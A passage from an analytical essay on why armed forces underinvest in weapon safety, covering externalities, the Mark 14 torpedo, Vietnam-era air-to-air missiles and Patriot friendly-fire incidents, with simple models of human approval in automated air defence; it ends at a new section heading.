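However, the charge goes too far as a description of the policy. Hegseth also ordered metrics of "mission impact", and those, along with usage, are to be the main basis for deciding which AI projects to fund or drop. He did not define mission impact, and it is much harder to measure than usage because someone has to work out what would have happened without the software. John Babick argues in a July 2026 article on the *Future Tech* page of the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) that a destroyer's second-in-command needs to know whether the AI will work when the satellite link drops, and whether sailors will trust it without ceasing to think for themselves. A daily count of users needs hardly anyone, but measuring such things takes people, and the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026,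 according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

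## The case that armies pay for only part of safety

Those who take the third position accept that generals want safe weapons, but expect an army to stop paying for safety roughly at the point where the remaining harm falls on others. Economists call such harm an externality, and the textbook example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing.

### Who bears the loss

If a drone with software that picks its targets misses an enemy tank, the force that launched it has lost a drone and still faces the tank. This endangers the force's own troops, so it has good reason to pay for better software.

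If the drone hits a minibus instead, the passengers suffer the harm, and the army suffers only some of the consequences. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. That still permits some civilian deaths, and the attacker makes the first judgement of what is excessive. Voters and legislators can punish carelessness, but only if they find out about it. Allies have more leverage because they can close a base or withdraw their troops. An army will therefore probably try harder to avoid killing an ally's soldiers than to avoid killing strangers.

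A drone that strikes across a border could start a war, and an AI system that its operators cannot stop might do damage anywhere. The army responsible would suffer too, which should make it careful, but it would bear only part of the harm. Suppose a precaution costs one country $20 million and spares each of ten countries, itself included, an expected loss of $10 million. The total benefit is $100 million, but the country that pays gets only $10 million of it, so it declines. Even if it took the precaution, a rival's weapons could still have the same fault. Few laws cover such failures, and there have been few disasters for the public to react to. Allies who live near the likely battlefield have the strongest reason to object.

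The formula for military value counts only harm to the force itself, h. Let g be the harm to everyone else, again as a fraction of capability, and let w be the weight the army gives to that harm, from 0 to 1. Then

V = c[r − (1 − r)(h + wg)]

With h = 0.5 and g = 4, an army that ignores outsiders' losses (w = 0) breaks even at a reliability of about 0.33. If it counts a quarter of those losses, it needs 0.6, and if it counts all of them, about 0.82. Law, alliances and public opinion raise w, but while w is below 1, an army can gain from fielding a weapon that does more harm than good overall.

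### Accidents as the price of superiority

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that a country seeking military superiority should expect accidents as a result. He thinks the United States is right to seek it, since a superior force may deter attacks. But deterrence works by influencing an enemy's decision to attack, so it can't prevent accidents. New technologies also spread. Once rivals have copied an American invention, their accidents can hurt Americans too, for example if a pathogen or computer virus escapes and crosses borders. Danzig expects rivals to have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets.

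He concludes that progress toward superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control, which for him includes accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions between complex systems. He thinks keeping humans "in the loop" brings little benefit, and less as time passes. He would rather the armed forces plan for accidents, design systems that fail gently, and work with opponents on shared reporting and contingency plans.

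Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so he cannot show whether they outweigh the benefits of superiority. His argument also fits the third position imperfectly. As CNAS summarises his view, technologies have unexpected consequences even when people take considerable care to control them, so even an army that paid for every precaution would have some accidents. Danzig has not turned against military AI, and in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said the Pentagon's rigid structure leads it to give AI and cyber operations too little weight.

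Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, is more worried about what happens before a system enters service. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that armies that merely believe they are in a race may field systems before they have finished testing them. He also points out that there was no AI arms race in the usual scholarly sense. By one definition, an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, and American defence research on AI in 2020 came to about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Those figures are old, but his main argument, about testing, doesn't depend on them.

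Armies are used to accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly a third of military deaths. A force that regards such losses as normal may tolerate an unreliable system if it badly wants what the system can do.

Scharre's most detailed case is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Engineers had planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, but schedule pressure led them to carry out only 33. The condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no similar foreign aircraft was driving the schedule, so the case is better evidence that armies skip safety tests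 than that rivalry makes them do it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that rivalry adds to the pressure. In this laboratory study, people played a simplified race, and those who lagged behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which offered them a chance to catch up. Generals have staffs, rules and careers to think about, so they may behave differently. Scharre himself sees pressure in the other direction, because armies want control over their own forces and systems they can trust. He thinks rigorous testing is a strength in the long run.

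### Why armies neglect even their own losses

Armies do not always respond promptly to harm that falls on themselves, as the Osprey aircraft shows. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that 28 serious and medium risks with the Osprey were still unresolved, with a median age of about nine years. Officials told the auditors that the remedies were expensive and slow to engineer, and that the services sharing the aircraft had fleets of different sizes. According to Defense One (2025), those services did not regularly exchange hazard and accident reports or emergency procedures, so one crew could run into a danger that another service already knew about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a review for the Navy also concluded that "risks continue to accumulate".

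Short command tours probably make such delays worse. If an officer holds a post for three years and a repair takes nine, he has to find the money and ground the aircraft, but his successors get the benefit. If he doesn't start the repair, any crash will probably happen after his tour ends.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, blames software failures on the "waterfall" method of development. A contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system, in that order. Soldiers and sailors try it only near the end. By then a confusing display is expensive to change, and nobody has learned how crews will use the system. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that attributes 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

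The cruiser USS Vincennes had such a display in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis air-defence system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in the Vietnam War, had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to work out the change by comparing readings taken at different times, in the middle of a fight. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the company in one meeting of a few hours.

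Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the 153-page official report on the shootdown, and none to RCA. He explains that military operators usually staff these inquiries and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. Similarly, after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold accountable the officials and companies behind its new touch-screen control software. The crew had lost track of which station controlled which propeller, and the designers of the controls had never consulted the Navy's specialists in fitting equipment to people.

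So even inside one navy, the people who choose a design are seldom the ones who drown when it fails. The deaths at Dhahran in 1991 fit this pattern. Specialists knew about the Patriot's timing error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Contractors have their own reason to be optimistic, because a bidder who admits that a system needs two more years of testing may lose to one who doesn't. According to Ding, established contractors also have little incentive to abandon the waterfall method, because they could lose lucrative programmes by switching. The National Academies made the general point in a report on Pentagon software that the market is unlikely to deliver what nobody rewards.

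Secrecy and peace then hide the results. Before the Vincennes incident, GAO auditors found that crews in Aegis tests could guess the direction and timing of the mock attacks. Some of the auditors' findings were classified, and outside engineers can't press for repairs to flaws they aren't allowed to read about. In peacetime, a missile can spend its whole service life in storage, and, as Scharre notes, an army doesn't get the feedback that a company gets from its customers.

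Ding describes one case in which software held up well. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned its flights with a program that its software unit, Kessel Run, had built in short cycles with constant advice from users. When demand overloaded the program, the unit made several repairs within 12 hours. This supports the argument for learning in use, at least for planning software. Ding doubts that such a loose method is appropriate for systems such as nuclear command.

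His evidence has limits. All four cases are American. Three are accidents, and he did not compare them with waterfall projects that went well, so they show how late user input can contribute to an accident but not how much it raises the risk. Inexperience also contributed to all three accidents, and exhaustion contributed to the McCain collision. Still, his cases make it hard to believe that an army will automatically fix problems that kill its own people.

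### When wider harm comes back to the force

A good reply to the third position is that armies can lose intelligence, allies and local support when they kill civilians, and commanders know this. In early 2025 Hegseth asked top commanders whether to cut a programme that helped them avoid civilian deaths, expecting them to agree that it got in the way of fighting. None wanted to abolish it, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Nine chose the option that kept most of it but still cut 65 per cent of the staff, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would make American attacks less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

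The commanders' reasons were military, as the reply predicts, but Hegseth cut the programme anyway. According to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, its central office went from 40 people to nine, and remaining staff said they could not investigate incidents such as the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A defence official maintained that Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, protects civilians better.

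Outside pressure had only a small effect. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the office's assessments of civilian harm, believes that Hegseth kept a remnant mostly so that he could say he was following the law. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that allies in a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation, although the United States had co-founded the group. Public criticism may have had more effect. After American strikes killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran, and Congress asked questions, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon might partly revive the programme. But people can criticise only what they learn about, and the Pentagon's figure of 153 civilians killed in 2025 leaves out everyone who died in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the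 Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

The most impressive record supporting the reply is that of nuclear weapons, none of which has ever detonated by accident despite many close calls. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) describes the safety technology and procedures that governments developed to prevent such a detonation. According to an article for the Federation of American Scientists, a report from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, dealt with what probability of an accidental explosion was acceptable as early as 1957. But an accidental explosion would most likely happen at a base at home or in an allied country. The American programme was much less careful about fallout from its tests, which drifted over other people.

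To separate the two views, researchers would need to compare faults that are equally serious and equally expensive to fix but endanger different people. If armies count wider harm, they should repair software that mistakes buses for trucks about as fast as software that mistakes friendly tanks for enemy ones, at least where they depend on allies or local support. If they count mainly their own losses, they should repair the first fault more slowly, and speed up once journalists report it. A long delay alone doesn't prove indifference to outsiders, because the military's own Osprey crews have waited nine years for a repair. A revived civilian-protection programme would also suggest that armies count wider harm, if its budget survived after the criticism died down.

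Escalation and loss of control are harder to test this way, because few such failures have happened. The best evidence would be an army paying for a precaution that made its weapons slower or less capable, before an accident forced it to and without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

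## Torpedoes and air-to-air missiles that failed in combat

A torpedo that fails to explode harms almost no one but the people who fired it, because the target sails on and its escorts learn that a submarine is nearby. If armed forces fix the faults that endanger their own people, they should fix this one quickly. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three serious faults, and it took about two years to fix them all.

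### The Mark 14 before the war

The Mark 14's exploder, the Mark 6, could set off the charge in two ways. If the torpedo struck a hull, the shock released a firing pin. If the torpedo passed underneath, the ship's steel disturbed the earth's magnetic field, and coils in the exploder picked up the change and released the same pin. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of torpedoes, preferred an explosion beneath the keel because ships had no armour there.

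The Bureau hardly ever tested the magnetic exploder with real explosives. In May 1926, engineers from its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, fired at an old submarine with a torpedo that carried the exploder. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's history of the Bureau, their first shot sank it, and they made no other destructive test before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots, one of which ran under the submarine without exploding. Either way, the Navy had very little evidence of how reliable the exploder was. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in two shots is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

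The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3* describes other tests that used practice warheads with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. The testers counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the target ship. The Bureau also kept the exploder so secret that the fleet got a dummy version without the magnetic feature, and did not begin to receive the real one until the summer of 1941. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four causes of premature explosions and told the Bureau that Newport was not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were not enough.

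The test equipment concealed a fault in the torpedo's depth control. The control worked by water pressure, and its designers had moved it near the tail, where it did not react properly. Newport checked the depth with a recorder inside the torpedo, which also measured pressure in a bad spot. The two errors matched, so the logs showed torpedoes running at the right depth. Engineers occasionally checked by firing through nets, but nets are hard to hang straight in a current, and when the two methods disagreed, the engineers believed the recorder. The Bureau had also made the warhead heavier without changing the practice version to match, so armed torpedoes ran deeper than the ones it tested.

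There was at least one clear warning, in 1938, when destroyer crews practising off Coronado, California, saw torpedoes come up with mud on their noses after hitting the bottom in 90 feet of water. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance.

### Three faults that hid one another

Captains complained about the Mark 14 soon after the war began. In March 1942 the Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, wrote to the Pacific Fleet's submarine commander about a depth error of four feet, and the Bureau told the other submarine forces a month later, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. The true error was more than eight feet.

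Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the southwest Pacific, measured the torpedoes' running depth himself. He did so without the Bureau's approval, which the Naval Submarine League calls a risk to his career. On 20 and 21 June 1942, the submarine Skipjack fired three torpedoes through a fishing net off Albany, Western Australia. One set for 10 feet went through the net at 25, according to WW2DB, an online database of the war. The three ran an average of 11 feet too deep. The Bureau rejected the result and suggested that Lockwood save his scarce torpedoes, the Naval Historical Society of Australia reports. He repeated the test with another submarine on 18 July, and torpedoes set for 10 feet cut the net at 21. On 1 August, the Navy officially told its forces that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep, and crews began to allow for it.

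Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes at the enemy, about a year's production, by the time Lockwood's crews ran the first net test. Using a net and three torpedoes, the crews established that the torpedoes ran deeper than set. The combat shots had not established this, partly because the faults sometimes cancelled out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run underneath and still damage it because the magnetic exploder went off. In other cases the Bureau's advice made matters worse. Early in 1942 it suggested setting torpedoes to pass 10 feet below the keel, which put them 20 feet below it in practice, often too far for the exploder to work.

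Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, crews could see the second fault, which was that the magnetic exploder could go off too early. A shallower torpedo entered a ship's magnetic field before reaching the hull and could explode as much as 50 feet too soon. Through a periscope, an early explosion looked much like a hit. Submariners believed that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau's analysts estimated no more than 2 per cent. Newport had run most of its tests at a single magnetic latitude, so it knew little about how the exploder would behave elsewhere.

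The Bureau proposed adjustments, but the submariners asked for a simple exploder instead. In the summer of 1943, almost a year after the problem came to light, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic feature. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to design torpedoes and by then commanded the submarines in the southwest Pacific, kept it in use until the spring of 1944. He wasn't satisfied with it, but he feared that nobody would improve it if everyone gave it up.

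Switching off the magnetic feature left only the contact pin, which had the third fault. The pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a hard, square hit, the impact pressed it against its guides, and the friction made it strike the cap too weakly or too late. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but that spring was too weak for later, faster torpedoes.

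On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa found one of the largest Japanese tankers afloat and stopped it with two salvoes. Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes in all and its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions. A careful shot at a stationary ship is likely to hit square on, and square hits jammed the firing pin. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found it in good condition. Within a month the submarine Haddock fired 11 torpedoes at a tanker it had already damaged, and none exploded.

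Lockwood, now in command at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired into a cliff and warheads without explosive dropped on steel plates. *Torpedoes* gives the drop as 900 feet, probably a misprint for 90, since a fall of about 90 feet produces the torpedo's top speed of 46 knots. The Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay. Lockwood's men and the Bureau both found that a square hit produced too much friction. Lockwood's men made the firing pin lighter, the Bureau preferred a stronger spring, and the Navy adopted both changes. By January 1944, 25 months after Pearl Harbor, the torpedoes were almost uniformly good.

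### Why the Bureau resisted

*Torpedoes* attributes the Bureau's resistance to "misplaced confidence in its own past work" rather than to a cover-up. An official history may understate the Bureau's fault, but the evidence from sea was confusing. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains claimed hits with over 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others with under 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same waters, so an official in Washington could reasonably suspect the captains.

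The captains also overestimated their success. Submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, but Japanese records later confirmed only 109, according to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*. About half of the claimed sinkings were therefore mistakes, which made the torpedo look more effective than it was.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many sinkings early explosions prevented. If 10 per cent of the 1,442 torpedoes exploded early, and would otherwise have done as well as the rest, the fault prevented about 12 sinkings that year. On the Bureau's estimate of 2 per cent, it prevented about two. Neither figure includes torpedoes that ran too deep or struck without exploding. Nobody reliably recorded how many did, so the total number of ships that escaped because of the delay is unknown.

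The Navy had every reason to want a torpedo that worked, and its crews were risking their lives to get close enough to fire one. The failures were certainly harmful, but they were hard to see through a periscope and hard to trace to a particular part, and the engineers who could correct them were in Newport, far from the submarines. Use in war exposed faults that years of trials had missed, as advocates of fielding weapons early rightly point out. But it mostly produced an argument, which the people who had to fight with the torpedo settled by running small, inexpensive tests.

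Blandy came to a similar view. In 1943 he told Newport that much of its wartime work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even on a peacetime budget. He ordered that the Navy adopt only torpedo devices that had passed tests in conditions as close as possible to battle.

### Germany's torpedoes

The German navy had already had very similar trouble. In October 1939 the submarine U-47 slipped into Scapa Flow, the main British fleet base, and sank the battleship Royal Oak at anchor. Wright (2010) concludes in *Wolves Without Teeth* that three of U-47's first four torpedoes were duds. The failures got little attention during the celebrations in Germany, although the captain had recorded them in his log.

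The problem became acute when Germany invaded Norway in April 1940. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noted in his war log on 16 April that U-47 had fired eight torpedoes at anchored transports without result (B.d.U., 1940). At least nine of the 22 torpedoes fired in northern waters over several days exploded early. One type of firing mechanism failed to arm about one time in ten, and had gone to the boats without adequate trials. In test shots on 19 April, an electric torpedo set to run at a depth of 2 metres ran at 3.5 to 4.7 metres.

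Dönitz had told his crews to switch from magnetic to contact firing, then had to reverse the order because a contact torpedo that runs too deep passes under the ship. He complained that he was burdening captains with contradictory orders. On 19 April he wrote that his boats were in effect unarmed, and he withdrew them from the waters off northern Norway. Nedelchev's *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis* attributes the failures only partly to the magnetic mechanism, which is often blamed for all of them. The contact mechanism was hardly better proven, as an inquiry found that the navy had test-fired it only twice, in 1928, before adopting it, according to Weapons and Warfare's *HMS Glorious sinking…*.

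News of the failures reached the top of the German navy much faster than it reached the top in the United States. Dönitz telephoned the head of the navy on 16 April, met the director of torpedo development the next day, and had the results of new depth trials two days after that. But Wright dates the correction of the depth fault to 1942, so the Germans, like the Americans, needed more than two years of war to fix their torpedoes. German commanders also disagreed about the evidence. In 1942 the head of the navy, Erich Raeder, signed a note denying that torpedo failures had risen noticeably off Norway and blaming poor results mainly on ordinary misses in difficult conditions. This is compatible with Dönitz's complaint, because the failure rate may have been high from the start.

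Wright argues that Germany missed its best opportunity because of the delay. Allied defences against submarines were weakest in the first years of the war and had improved greatly by the time the torpedoes worked. Wright does not say how many ships escaped, and submarines sank about 1,900 in the first three years despite their faulty torpedoes.

### Missiles over Vietnam

Two decades after Blandy's order, American pilots over North Vietnam had a similar complaint about their missiles. Their main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, at first had no built-in gun, so its crews depended entirely on missiles (Duddy, 2025, *FLASHBACK*). The AIM-7 Sparrow homed on radar waves that the fighter bounced off the target, while the AIM-9 Sidewinder and some versions of the AIM-4 Falcon homed on heat.

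Fighting began in 1965, and in July 1968 the Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why the missiles did so badly. His findings are in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report. Navy and Air Force pilots had fired almost 600 missiles and could expect about one kill for every ten attempts. Ault's team divided a Sparrow shot into stages and estimated the chance of success at each one.

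| Stage | Newly made missiles in tests | Fleet firings at home | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's control system and missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew uses the missile correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Whole shot succeeds | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Every stage has to work, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In combat, this was 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74, or about 0.13. The largest fall in the table came between tests of new missiles and practice firings by the fleet in the United States, when the success rate dropped by more than half. The Navy could therefore have found much of the problem before combat.

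Handling accounts for some of that fall. Aircraft carry an air-to-air missile on many flights before firing it, and each flight, landing and reloading can damage it. The loading crews also handled bombs, and Ault's team observed that "[m]issiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs". A faulty Sparrow guidance unit sent to the United States for repair took nine months or more to return. The Navy had cut back planned reliability studies at the factory for lack of money, and tests of new missiles there did not properly imitate combat.

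Another cause was that the Sparrow had been designed to hit large bombers flying high and straight, not small fighters turning hard at low altitude. It took about 5.2 seconds from the start of the radar's settling time to launch, during which a jet at 500 knots travels about 1.3 kilometres. The rules often required pilots to identify a target by sight before firing, which brought them too close to benefit from the Sparrow's long range. Pilots also had little guidance in the cockpit on when a shot would work. At a missile range in California, experienced pilots took about half of their simulated shots from positions where the missile could not have hit.

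Evidence on the Falcon is much thinner. According to *The Hughes Falcon Missile Family*, designers of early American air-to-air missiles wanted them to intercept bombers and did not make them agile enough to catch fighters. In the online forum thread *AIM-4 performance*, PraetorH (2011) reports five kills in 48 attempted launches in Vietnam but names no source. Even if the count is right, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 per cent, so it can't show whether the Falcon was better or worse than the other missiles. PraetorH also says the Falcon had no proximity fuze, which would have set off the warhead on a near miss.

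As with the torpedoes, the services clearly wanted better weapons. Both had studied the missiles repeatedly since 1965, and in its review the Naval Air Systems Command complained that some recommendations recurred from one report to the next. The review team identified more than 200 problems. The Navy had also kept working on the radar missile's performance while its reliability stayed at an "unacceptably low level". Ault instead wanted to freeze the designs as early as possible so that engineers could concentrate on reliability, even at the expense of most performance improvements. During the three months of his review, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows in combat and shot down no aircraft with them.

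The effect of the poor results is again only a rough guess. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, an article posted by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, reports 27 hits from 340 Sparrow launches in the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, or 8 per cent. That is lower than Ault's 13 per cent, perhaps because the two figures cover different launches. If Sparrows had done as well in combat as in fleet firings at home, 340 launches would have produced about 78 hits. The number of extra aircraft shot down would have been smaller than the number of extra hits, since crews often fired several missiles at the same aircraft.

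### How much training can explain

Ault's best-known recommendation was a school for fighter crews at Miramar, California, which became TOPGUN. He also asked for more practice missiles and for instrumented ranges that could show pilots whether a shot would have hit. In the first phase of the air war, from 1965 to 1968, the Navy and Air Force together shot down about two North Vietnamese fighters for each one they lost, compared with ten to one in Korea, according to War on the Rocks. By the usual account, the Navy's ratio rose steeply when the air war resumed in 1972, while the Air Force, which had not changed its training in the same way, did little better than before.

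This is good evidence that training helped, because both services flew the F-4 and fired many of the same missiles. But they flew different missions and did not always meet the same opponents. So few aircraft were lost in air combat that a handful of fights could change a ratio considerably.

The table suggests a limit to what training could do for the Sparrow. If crews in combat had made as few mistakes as the testers of new missiles did, and nothing else had changed, the chance of success would have risen from 0.13 to 0.19, and about four shots in five would still have failed. Making the missile and the aircraft's control system work as well in combat as in those tests would have raised it to 0.27. Crew mistakes and equipment faults can't be fully separated, though, since some of the mistakes came from a cockpit that did not show crews when to fire.

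Hit rates in the later phase, 1972 and 1973, also suggest that the missiles' performance improved only slightly. Across both services, the Sparrow's rate rose from 8 to 11 per cent and the Sidewinder's from 16 to 19, according to CSBA's article. Duddy agrees that modest changes to the missiles during the war made no significant difference. Training could still have raised the Navy's exchange ratio substantially by helping pilots get into a firing position more often and avoid being shot down, which hit rates don't measure.

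In the Gulf War of 1991, a newer version of the Sparrow hit its target 51 per cent of the time and the Sidewinder 67 per cent. The enemy and conditions were different, so better missiles do not explain all of the improvement. But it took more than 20 years after Ault's review for the Sparrow's success rate in combat to approach the rate that new Sparrows had achieved in tests in 1968.

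## Air defence systems that shot at their own side

An air-to-air missile that fails usually misses its target, but an air-defence weapon can also hit a friendly aircraft, because friendly aircraft share the sky with the attackers and the crew may have less than a minute to tell them apart. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), American forces mistook the approaching Japanese aircraft for 12 B-17 bombers due in from the mainland. When the real B-17s arrived later that morning, anti-aircraft crews fired on them although they were in plain view.

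Computers played no part in that. They now do much of the sorting of targets and, in some modes, the firing. A rule that makes the computer wait for a person may save a friendly pilot, but the few seconds of delay may also let an incoming missile through.

### Two kinds of error

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or radar station sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft automatically sends back a coded reply. IFF can confirm only friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code. Crews therefore look at other evidence, such as the aircraft's height, speed and route, and the positions that friendly aircraft report over data networks like Link 16, which connects American ships and fighters.

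They can also choose how much to leave to the computer. In manual operation, a person picks the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and a person fires. In automatic mode, the weapon fires at whatever meets its criteria unless somebody stops it in time.

Suppose an air defence battery's radar tracks 1,000 objects, of which 20 are hostile and 980 are friendly. Its software recognises 99 per cent of the hostile objects and mistakes 1 per cent of the friendly ones for hostile. If the battery fires at everything the software identifies as hostile, it will fire on average at 19.8 hostile objects and 9.8 friendly ones. About a third of its targets will be friendly, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of all objects correctly. Raising the detection rate to 99.9 per cent leaves that share at about a third, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1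 per cent lowers it to about 5 per cent.

Now add an operator who must approve each shot. One who pays attention and has other information, such as flight plans, might stop 90 per cent of the mistaken engagements but also wrongly hold back 5 per cent of the correct ones. Another, who nearly always agrees with the computer, might stop only 10 per cent of the mistaken ones and none of the correct ones. (All these rates are invented for the example.)

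| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Who decides | Friends fired on | Attackers let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Computer alone | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | Attentive operator | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | Operator who nearly always agrees | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| 200 | Computer alone | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | Attentive operator | 0.8 | 11.9 |

With 20 attackers, the attentive operator spares about nine friendly aircraft and lets one more attacker through. With 200, the same operator spares about seven and lets ten more attackers through. A captain whose ship could sink after one hit might reasonably prefer automatic fire in that case. A heavy attack also leaves less time to check each track. An operator who nearly always agrees with the system protects hardly any friendly aircraft, even though a human formally approves every shot.

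### The Patriot in 1991 and 2003

At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery didn't fire at an incoming Scud because of a timing error. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth can't be written exactly in binary. The computer cut off the extra digits, losing about 0.000000095 seconds at every count. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to a third of a second. The GAO calculated in a 1992 report that the system was then searching for the Scud 687 metres from the right place. As a result, it didn't detect the missile.

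Restarting the computer reset the clock and took about a minute. The Army had warned crews that very long running times could cause trouble, but had not specified how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the 28 soldiers died. A rule about who could authorise a launch would have made no difference, because neither the crew nor the computer had a target.

In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriots hit at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types used worldwide, not just the threats in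 Iraq. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed, and the battery did not have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what the aircraft was.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. They shot down the Tornado, killing both men aboard. A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a Patriot radar was targeting him, and he fired at the radar and damaged it.

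On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the sequence. Since the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers readied. He did not order anyone to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

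In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. The Patriots engaged two friendly aircraft, which amounts to 0.005 per cent of the sorties but 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 engagements.

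The board found that IFF had performed very poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that battery crews knew too little about what was happening around them, and that designers had built the system to work largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never made. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training. Judging by the results against ballistic missiles, keeping launchers on standby did little harm to the defence in 2003, but Iraq's attack was light.

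John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for decades, studied the crews' part in the two losses and blamed uncritical trust in automation, which researchers call overtrust. In *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 paper for CNAS, he wrote that testers had seen the software misclassify aircraft since the 1980s. Yet the Army drilled its crews in fixed routines, which gave them little practice at judging when the software was wrong. Hawley thinks supervising an automatic weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to recognise unusual cases that the designers did not foresee. He doubts that requiring human approval does much good if the human lacks that expertise.

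### Misread and missing data at sea

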